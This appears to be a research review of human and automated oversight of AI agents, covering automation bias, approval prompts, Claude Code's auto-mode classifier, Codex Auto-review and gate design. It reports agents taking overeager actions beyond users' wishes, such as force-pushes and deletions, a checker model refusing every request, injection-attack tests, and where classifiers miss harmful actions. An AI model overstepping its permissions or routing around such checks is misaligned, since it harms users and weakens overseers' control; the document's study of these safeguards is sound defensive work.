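A pathology experiment found a much lower rate, partly because it counted differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumor cells in a sample. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of them, or about 7%. The 560 estimates include every case in which the AI was right or already agreed with the expert. The experts changed their judgement to match the AI only 67 times, and 57% of those changes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make the estimates less accurate.

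These percentages have different denominators, so a team cannot treat them as a range and pick a value for its own monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A team therefore needs to measure for itself how often people accept wrong flags and how often they miss unflagged harm.

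### Changing how the advice appears

#### Confidence scores

A monitor could show its confidence in each finding, so that people would trust strong findings more than weak ones. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested this in 2020 by asking people to predict, with help from a model, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The participants probably had little information that the model lacked, so they could not improve on its low-confidence predictions.

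When harm is rare, even a command with a 95% risk score may well be harmless, so the display should show how often commands flagged with similar scores have been harmful.

#### Reasons

Explanations let people check a monitor's reasoning, but can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

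*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, who asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients described in short vignettes. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without help. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw explanations showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, so the explanations did little to help clinicians notice the bias.

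Citations seem to have a similar effect. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer, whether or not they thought the answer was correct. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought at least one did.

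The 8-in-23 figure does not prove that citations caused physicians to give up correct answers. The study did not randomly assign supportive citations, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The samples are also small, but the difference is large enough to make citations a questionable safeguard unless people can check them properly.

The format of the advice matters too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several kinds of explanation and found that radiologists diagnosed most accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step. That result is for overall accuracy, which can improve even if people accept more wrong advice, as happened with CORA.

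A useful database alert would give a reason the engineer can check in seconds. For example, the engineer can easily verify "This table received 340 orders today" if the alert links to the rows. A vaguer reason, such as "This table appears to contain important production data", is less useful because it sounds plausible whether or not it is true.

#### Judging before seeing the advice

Requiring a supervisor to decide before seeing the monitor's verdict means they have to look at the action first. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this kind of requirement reduces overreliance. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

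Chanda's physicians all answered before they saw CORA's advice, which shows that making a judgement first does not fully protect people from overreliance. The order of judgement and advice may matter less for overall accuracy than for overreliance. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether they received the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

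Some tools give advice before the user has time to form an independent judgement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that makes suggestions while the doctor is still gathering information, and found signs of overreliance. An approval prompt that opens with the monitor's verdict has the same problem, because the reviewer reads the verdict before judging the action.

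Requiring engineers to judge every action independently would defeat the purpose of most monitors. It is more practical for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database. The engineer could be required to state what the database contains before seeing the monitor's verdict.

#### Evidence beside the verdict

Skitka also tested whether people ignore evidence that contradicts a computer or fail to look at it. In a written scenario, 70 students learned that a computer reported a fire in one aircraft engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and were told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Overall, they showed no preference for the computer and usually followed whichever source was more reliable.

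The bias disappeared when both sources were equally prominent. This suggests that the students in the simulated flights followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not check the gauges. A written scenario is much less demanding than a flight, and people had time to read everything. Still, the result supports showing a sample of the table's rows beside the monitor's verdict instead of on another screen.

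A better display of flags does not help people judge the actions that the monitor passes. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses operators who fail to react when a computer gives no alarm. A monitor that marks unflagged actions with a green check, as AI Consult does, could make this failure more likely. A neutral label such as "no known pattern found" is more accurate than "safe", though it may not make people check more.

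### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. To judge an agent's proposed step, a person has to understand the task, follow what the agent has done, and anticipate what could go wrong. People who delegate work to agents get less practice at all three. Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

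People's approvals can also create a feedback loop, because developers often use them to train and evaluate agents. A tired supervisor is more likely to approve a plan that is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, they may train the agent to write more such plans, which makes careful checking less likely.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts could let harmful changes through, but they do not show that the developers have lost any skill. Another study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it measured brain activity during writing, not the ability to supervise an agent. Nobody has yet measured the complete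 feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of lost skill in colonoscopy. They studied four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps during the procedure. In colonoscopies performed without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the decline. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing the ability to recognize a growth.

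People may not notice such a decline in themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites work on language-model assistance in which fluent help left people feeling they understood a subject well but taught them the least.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize a long series of actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Penda's experience partly supports the objection, because clinicians learned to resolve more alerts after coaching. But resolving an alert is easier to learn than noticing a problem that the monitor missed, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice does not eliminate complacency.

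Another objection is that better explanations and logs will give supervisors what they need. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that people will read explanations with the same declining attention, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The experiments on biased and wrong medical advice are consistent with this argument.

Proposed remedies include rotating supervisors between tasks, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Earlier research supports giving people some of the work back. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes as well established the finding that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. That evidence comes from monitoring tasks with simpler automation and may not fully apply to supervising AI agents.

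Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking signs of inattention, such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could also use to judge performance. Supervisors who know they are being tracked may leave prompts open for longer without reading them more carefully.

### Complacency behind a gate

A gate can also make people complacent, even though it does not depend on their attention to work. If the supervisor knows that a gate blocks dangerous commands, every command that runs appears to have passed a safety check. The supervisor may stop examining them, just as Skitka's students stopped watching the gauges while the aid was silent.

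None of these experiments tested a blocking gate. The closest measurement is the difference between 41% and 3% of events missed in the simulated flights, and a gate could have a larger or smaller effect. People may find a gate more reassuring than a silent warning system because they know it can stop an action. But they could also become more careful if the gate often blocks harmless work and they come to doubt its accuracy.

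Engineers may also lose their skills faster with a gate than with warnings. With deny-and-continue, the gate refuses a deletion and the agent tries something else, so the engineer may never see the dangerous proposal. An engineer who reviews warnings sees at least some of what goes wrong. If the gate later fails or refers a difficult case to the engineer, the engineer will have had little recent practice. This follows from Bainbridge's argument, but the colonoscopy study does not test it, because those doctors used an advisory system and still made every decision.

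Complacency does less damage with a gate, however, because the gate stops the actions it flags even if the engineer isn't paying attention. Suppose a monitor flags 83 of 100 harmful actions. If the monitor only advises, an attentive engineer who heeds 80% of correct flags and catches half of the unflagged harmful actions stops about 75 in total. A complacent engineer who heeds only 13.6% of correct flags and doesn't check unflagged actions stops about 11. With a gate, about 92 harmful actions are stopped if the engineer is attentive, and 83 if the engineer is completely inattentive. Complacency therefore lets through about 64 more harmful actions when the monitor only advises, and about nine more when it blocks.

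The difference is smaller if the gate misses more. At 40% recall, the gate and the attentive engineer together would stop 70 harmful actions, and the gate alone would stop 40. A company that relies on people to catch what such a gate misses should give them time to examine the actions that pass.

Reviewing a weekly sample of passed actions, without seeing the gate's verdict, would give an engineer some practice at judging them. But at a rate of one harmful action in about 59,000, a random sample of 50 a week would include a harmful action about once every 23 years. The engineer would soon learn to expect none, so the company would have to plant some harmful examples in the sample.

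## Review comments, approval prompts and automatic blocking in coding

Software companies use advice, approval prompts and gates on the same kind of work, so coding offers a fairly direct comparison of the three. The time available for a decision depends on what the agent is doing. Its finished code usually waits in a pull request, a proposed change that someone has to accept before it joins the main code, so a comment can prevent harm hours after the agent has stopped working. A shell command is an instruction that the computer carries out directly, and it takes effect as soon as it runs.

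### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every pull request inside the company. The reviewer posts comments, which the person who wrote the change may ignore. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Earlier reviewers mostly saw only the changed lines, but this one can read the whole code base and run code. With that access, it found more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

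Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They wanted findings that maximize this quantity:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

The first term is the chance that the comment is right, multiplied by the loss it would prevent. The others are the effort of checking the comment and the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes another five, and catching a real bug saves an hour. The comment is then worth posting if it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that would save two minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right.

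The formula values each comment separately, but a developer who has read ten wrong comments may skip the eleventh, which is another reason to favor precision. OpenAI instead favors catching as many mistakes as possible in the automated checks that grade a model's code during training, and no developer has to read the false alarms from those checks.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent and 53% for those written by people. Hospital clinicians rarely accept such a large share of their alerts.

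Like a hospital's override rate, the 52.7% doesn't measure the heed rate, because it covers wrong comments as well as right ones. The gap between 46% and 53% may exist because the reviewer is less accurate on agent-written code, or because people care less about code they did not write.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee. They report that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix, but give no figure.

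People who review agents' code may also become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent rose by 9.1 percentage points with repeated exposure. The rise was 3.8 points for Devin and at most 2 points for Codex and Cursor. Among reviewers who had handled work from several agents, approval of Codex, Copilot and Devin rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points. These similar rises suggest that the reviewers changed, but the samples were small, and the agents may all have improved.

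### Approval prompts and the rules that avoid them

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits and commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in an earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 10,000 is harmful, even a perfect supervisor approves 99.99% of commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything they see, but the two rates measure different things. A plan is in ordinary language, appears once, and concerns choices that the developer has opinions about. Rejecting it is also easy, because the user can choose to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. Many of the rejections are probably requests for a better approach and have nothing to do with danger.

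An approval prompt can be hard to judge when it shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 31 cases, among 290 user reports, in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader can't judge the prompt without opening the file.

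Many people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing any shell command, because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

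In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, and 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote (61%) and among the others (67%), and the gap could easily be due to chance.

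A company therefore can't assume that developers who examine an agent's code also examine its commands. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers kept logs of what their agents did or audited them.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents reported less careful review than those who had not. Of those who had heard of one, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers volunteered for the survey and described their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

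Written rules can also fail by leaving too much undecided. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond what the user had requested. This group stopped only 40% of all such actions, compared with 60% for people without rules who reviewed every action individually.

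### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with a blocking gate. Anthropic describes the following sequence:

1. **Allow rules.** Tools that only read or search run at once, and so do commands that match a narrow rule written by the user. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run without a check, because developers can normally review and reverse them through version control, which records earlier versions of the files.
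3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a second language model. It answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run immediately.
4. **Reasoning stage.** If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. **Deny-and-continue.** Along with the reason for a refusal, Claude receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around it.
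6. **Return to the human.** After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the session has no user to ask, it ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. The drawback is that if the agent looks up a job number and then cancels that job, the classifier can't determine whose job it was.

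#### What each stage gets wrong

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage reduces wrongful refusals from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the system miss more than twice as many overeager actions.

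The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier's miss rate on those could be quite different.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. When one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

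Anthropic considers the 17% a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, says that terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode. It still advises against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations.

#### What refusals reveal

Customers' experience shows that auto mode interrupts people less, but provides little evidence about whether its refusals are right. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work".

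False alarms alone could produce that figure. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a wrongful refusal, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the refusals to find out whether they prevented harm.

Some of these customers still use approval prompts for part of their work. A Gusto engineer switches auto mode off for changes to live infrastructure and checks each action personally. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

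### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent checks fewer actions because it starts from a sandbox. By default, Codex can edit files in one working area but cannot use the network, and it needs permission to go beyond those limits. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers these requests in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

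- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed permission to go outside it. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7.
- After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Three interruptions are 240 times fewer, close to the roughly 200-fold reduction OpenAI reports overall. The sandbox also greatly reduced the workload by making a decision unnecessary for 93% of the actions. But the reviewer doesn't check those actions, so it can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files in its own working area.

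The example doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. If it caught the same share in the example, and all seven denials were right, it probably approved about one harmful action. OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of safety because users approve nearly everything.

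According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex receives the reason for a denial and has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. It stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy does not allow users to override that kind of denial. Similarly, Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside the company, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

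Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer can read what the agent's tools returned and can occasionally look things up. It can therefore check who owns a job before the agent cancels it, but it is also exposed to any misleading text in those results.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and its classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

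The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

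Requiring each command to pass both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone would have stopped, and a person would have had to answer every prompt.

The person adds so little partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. The commands the classifier allowed may have looked more harmless than the ones it blocked.

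The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

#### How far the result carries

Anthropic designed the study and published the results itself, and it sells the product that won. It did not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in the same sessions, so the comparison covers only how often each let harmful commands through.

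The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code was not theirs and a mistake would not hurt them. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more closely. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to recognize than a plausible action that goes slightly too far. That probably helped the classifier too, since it caught 89% of these commands but only 83% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

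Yan's participants who had to approve every action did far better, at 60%. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and the session was short, with frequent overreach. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which made the difference. But 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention, and it may not apply to a team whose prompts are few and readable.

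The study's most important gap is that no group saw the classifier's advice beside the prompt. It compared unassisted people with a gate, so it doesn't show how a gate compares with a warning. If a third group had seen a warning on each of the 937 commands that the classifier flagged, heeded 80% of the warnings, and caught the same six unflagged commands, it would have stopped about 72% of the dangerous commands. The gate's lead would then have been 17 percentage points instead of 75.

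People who see warnings would have to heed more than 99% of them to stop as many dangerous commands as the gate does. Any advantage of warnings would have to come mainly from harmless commands that the classifier wrongly flags, since a person can let those through and the gate cannot. To measure that advantage, a study would have to plant harmless commands that the classifier flags, along with the dangerous ones.

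Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a setting in the code editor VS Code that would make such a comparison possible. Under "Assisted permissions", a language model judges each action. Actions it approves run without a prompt, and the person decides on the rest. Every prompt is therefore also a warning, because it appears only when the model has not approved the action. Microsoft gives no figures for how often people refuse these actions.

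Yan tested something similar and found no sign that filtering made people more careful. The group with model-filtered prompts stopped 54% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw every action. But the prompts didn't show that a model had objected, so the effect of a visible warning remains untested.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

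There are several reasons to doubt that the two groups of sessions were otherwise alike, which makes the comparison less convincing. At the time, users had to opt in to auto mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even with equally good protection in both modes.

The way sessions are flagged could also create a difference between the modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because refused actions also trigger flags, the rate would be 2.4%. Serious harm would then appear less than half as common in auto mode, even though the true rate was the same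 in both.

Manual sessions may also include commands that ran under a broad allow rule without a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules, so some of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody checked before. That benefits users, but it doesn't show that the classifier judges better than a person who reads the prompt.

A stronger test would assign sessions to the two modes at random and count serious harm in all of them, flagged or not. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are consistent with auto mode being safer in practice, but they are weak evidence of how much safer it is.

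### Outside tests

Anthropic paid two outside organisations to test auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used Apollo's findings to strengthen the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of this test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to the examples it had studied.

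The second organisation, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions planted to turn the agent against its user. In this test, the attack success rate depended more on the model than on the gate. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without permission checks, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

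#### Ambiguous requests

Tests that Anthropic did not commission, and that were designed to be difficult, have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the limits were not, such as a request to clean up old files that didn't say whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 37% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of those that were permitted.

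Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. An employee had noticed each of the overeager actions in Anthropic's sample, whereas many of those in the benchmark broke limits that the user never stated.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They ran the same 128 tasks in newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and in a third product, Qwen Code. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had each product's checker judge the recorded actions again.

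| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error and changed what the agents tried. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an action outside them in 384 runs. For this kind of mistake, a clear instruction to the agent worked better than any of the gates.

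Real users may get worse results. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were always correct and complete. The Claude Code sample is also small, because its agent proposed only 24 actions that went too far. The checker was inconsistent as well, missing 13, 10 and 16 of those actions when it judged them three times under the original requests.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, the Codex reviewer recognized that 30 medium-risk actions had little user authorization, but approved 16 of them. In explaining nearly all of these approvals, it mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A company that wants its limits enforced has to tell the reviewer that low risk does not make up for missing permission.

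A more capable model is not always a better gate, even when it lowers the miss rate. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's default checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model had refused every request that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when the checker gives no verdict. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

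#### Commands with hidden effects

A checker that reads a command has the same problem as a person who reads a prompt, because the text may not show what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for removing temporary build files. Its effect depends on a file in the project, so it deletes only the build files in one project but also deletes the source code in another.

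They built a gate called Caper that first runs the agent's command in an isolated copy of the project without network access. A language model then reads a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay; if not, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. This added about half a second for each approved command, on top of the roughly three seconds the model took to decide.

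Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode and with no checks on two sets of tasks. One set contained a variety of dangers. In the other, the harm was always hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run.

| Check | Varied tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Auto mode prevented only about a quarter of the harm in the first set of tasks and an eighth in the second. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so these results do not measure the product as Anthropic sells it. Wu and colleagues also designed Caper and one of the two sets of tasks. But the weakness they identify does not depend on the model. A classifier without access to a tool's contents has to guess, and making it stricter also blocks harmless work.

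Another of their experiments supports this. The gate blocked 62% of harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones when a model only predicted what each command would do, but only 1% when it had the actual effects. The method works only for effects that Caper can undo, such as changes to files. Caper can't take back an email or a payment, so those still need a decision before they happen.

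The independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and, in the meantime, prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

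## Choosing a response for each kind of action

Evidence from coding favors a gate for clearly dangerous commands, while evidence from hospitals favors warnings for most drug orders. A company whose agents take many kinds of action needs a way to decide which actions to gate and which to warn about, because a single response for everything will either interrupt people too often or let serious harm through.

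### Sorting actions by their effects

The company should start by listing what its agents can do, grouped by effect and not by tool. The same command can delete a table in a test copy or in the live database, and the two deserve different responses. If an agent never needs a particular action, the company can remove the permission and stop there. For every other action, it should ask five questions:

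1. How severe is the harm, and who suffers it? If a mistake costs less than the time it takes to read a warning, a log entry is enough.
2. Can someone undo the action? If so, it can usually run, with a log or a comment for later review.
3. Would a person who receives a warning have time to stop the harm? If not, the action has to wait for a check.
4. How often are the monitor's flags right? The lower the precision, the worse the harm must be, compared with a wrongful stop, to justify a gate.
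5. Does the person know something relevant that the monitor doesn't? If so, a soft stop or an approval prompt makes use of that knowledge. If not, a gate can decide instead.

The definition of an unsafe action in *OSGuard* is a useful checklist for the first question. It covers side effects the task doesn't require, such as destroying or exposing data, weakening security, acting on the wrong target, running untrusted content and using a broader operation than necessary. It also includes creating an external commitment, which is easy to overlook. An agent that accepts a supplier's terms by email may do more damage than one that deletes a file.

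The fourth question needs a separate answer for each kind of action. In the million-action example, only 2% of all flags are correct. But if one production deletion in 100 is harmful, about 68% of the same monitor's flags on deletions are correct. A gate on deletions would then be worthwhile even if a harmful deletion is only half as bad as a wrongful stop.

Sometimes the company can change the action so that a milder response is enough. It can have the agent rename a table and delete it 30 days later, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that someone can act on a warning before they are sent. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together.

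The Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends a similar way of sorting actions. Its companion report on agents calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It cites a Singapore government framework that asks for human approval in four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user. Neither list includes what the reviewer knows, so a company that relied on them alone could send an irreversible action to someone who has no basis for judging it.

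The companion report also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Showing that an agent is reliable takes a long record when harm is rare. After 1,000 deletions without a harmful one, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for reversible edits, but not for deletions that could each destroy the only copy of a table.

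### Six actions and their responses

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Is there time for a warning to work? | What might a person know that the monitor doesn't? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit under version control | Yes | Yes, until the change joins the main code | What the code is supposed to do | Let it run and comment at review |
| Production deletion | Only from a backup | No | Whether anyone still needs the data | Hard stop that the data's owner can lift |
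| Payment | Sometimes | Rarely, once the money has left | Whether the company owes the money | Approval prompt for new payees and large amounts; log the rest |
| Drug order | Yes, until the patient takes the drug | Usually | The patient's history and how urgent the treatment is | Soft stop, with hard stops for a short list |
| Disputed factual claim | Usually, with a correction | Usually | The context and the quality of the sources | Side note with sources |
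| Upload of confidential data | No | No | Whether the recipient has a right to the data | Hard stop that the data's owner can lift |

**File edit.** With version control, a bad edit usually wastes only the time it takes to restore the file. Asking about every edit would take longer. The exceptions are files that take effect on their own, such as a script that runs whenever someone saves it, and the company should treat edits to those files as commands.

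Deleting a production table can do all its harm within seconds, while wrongly refusing the deletion usually causes only a short delay. The table's owner should decide, because the user who asked the agent to tidy up may know little about the table. A backup makes the deletion less serious only if someone has recently checked that the backup works.

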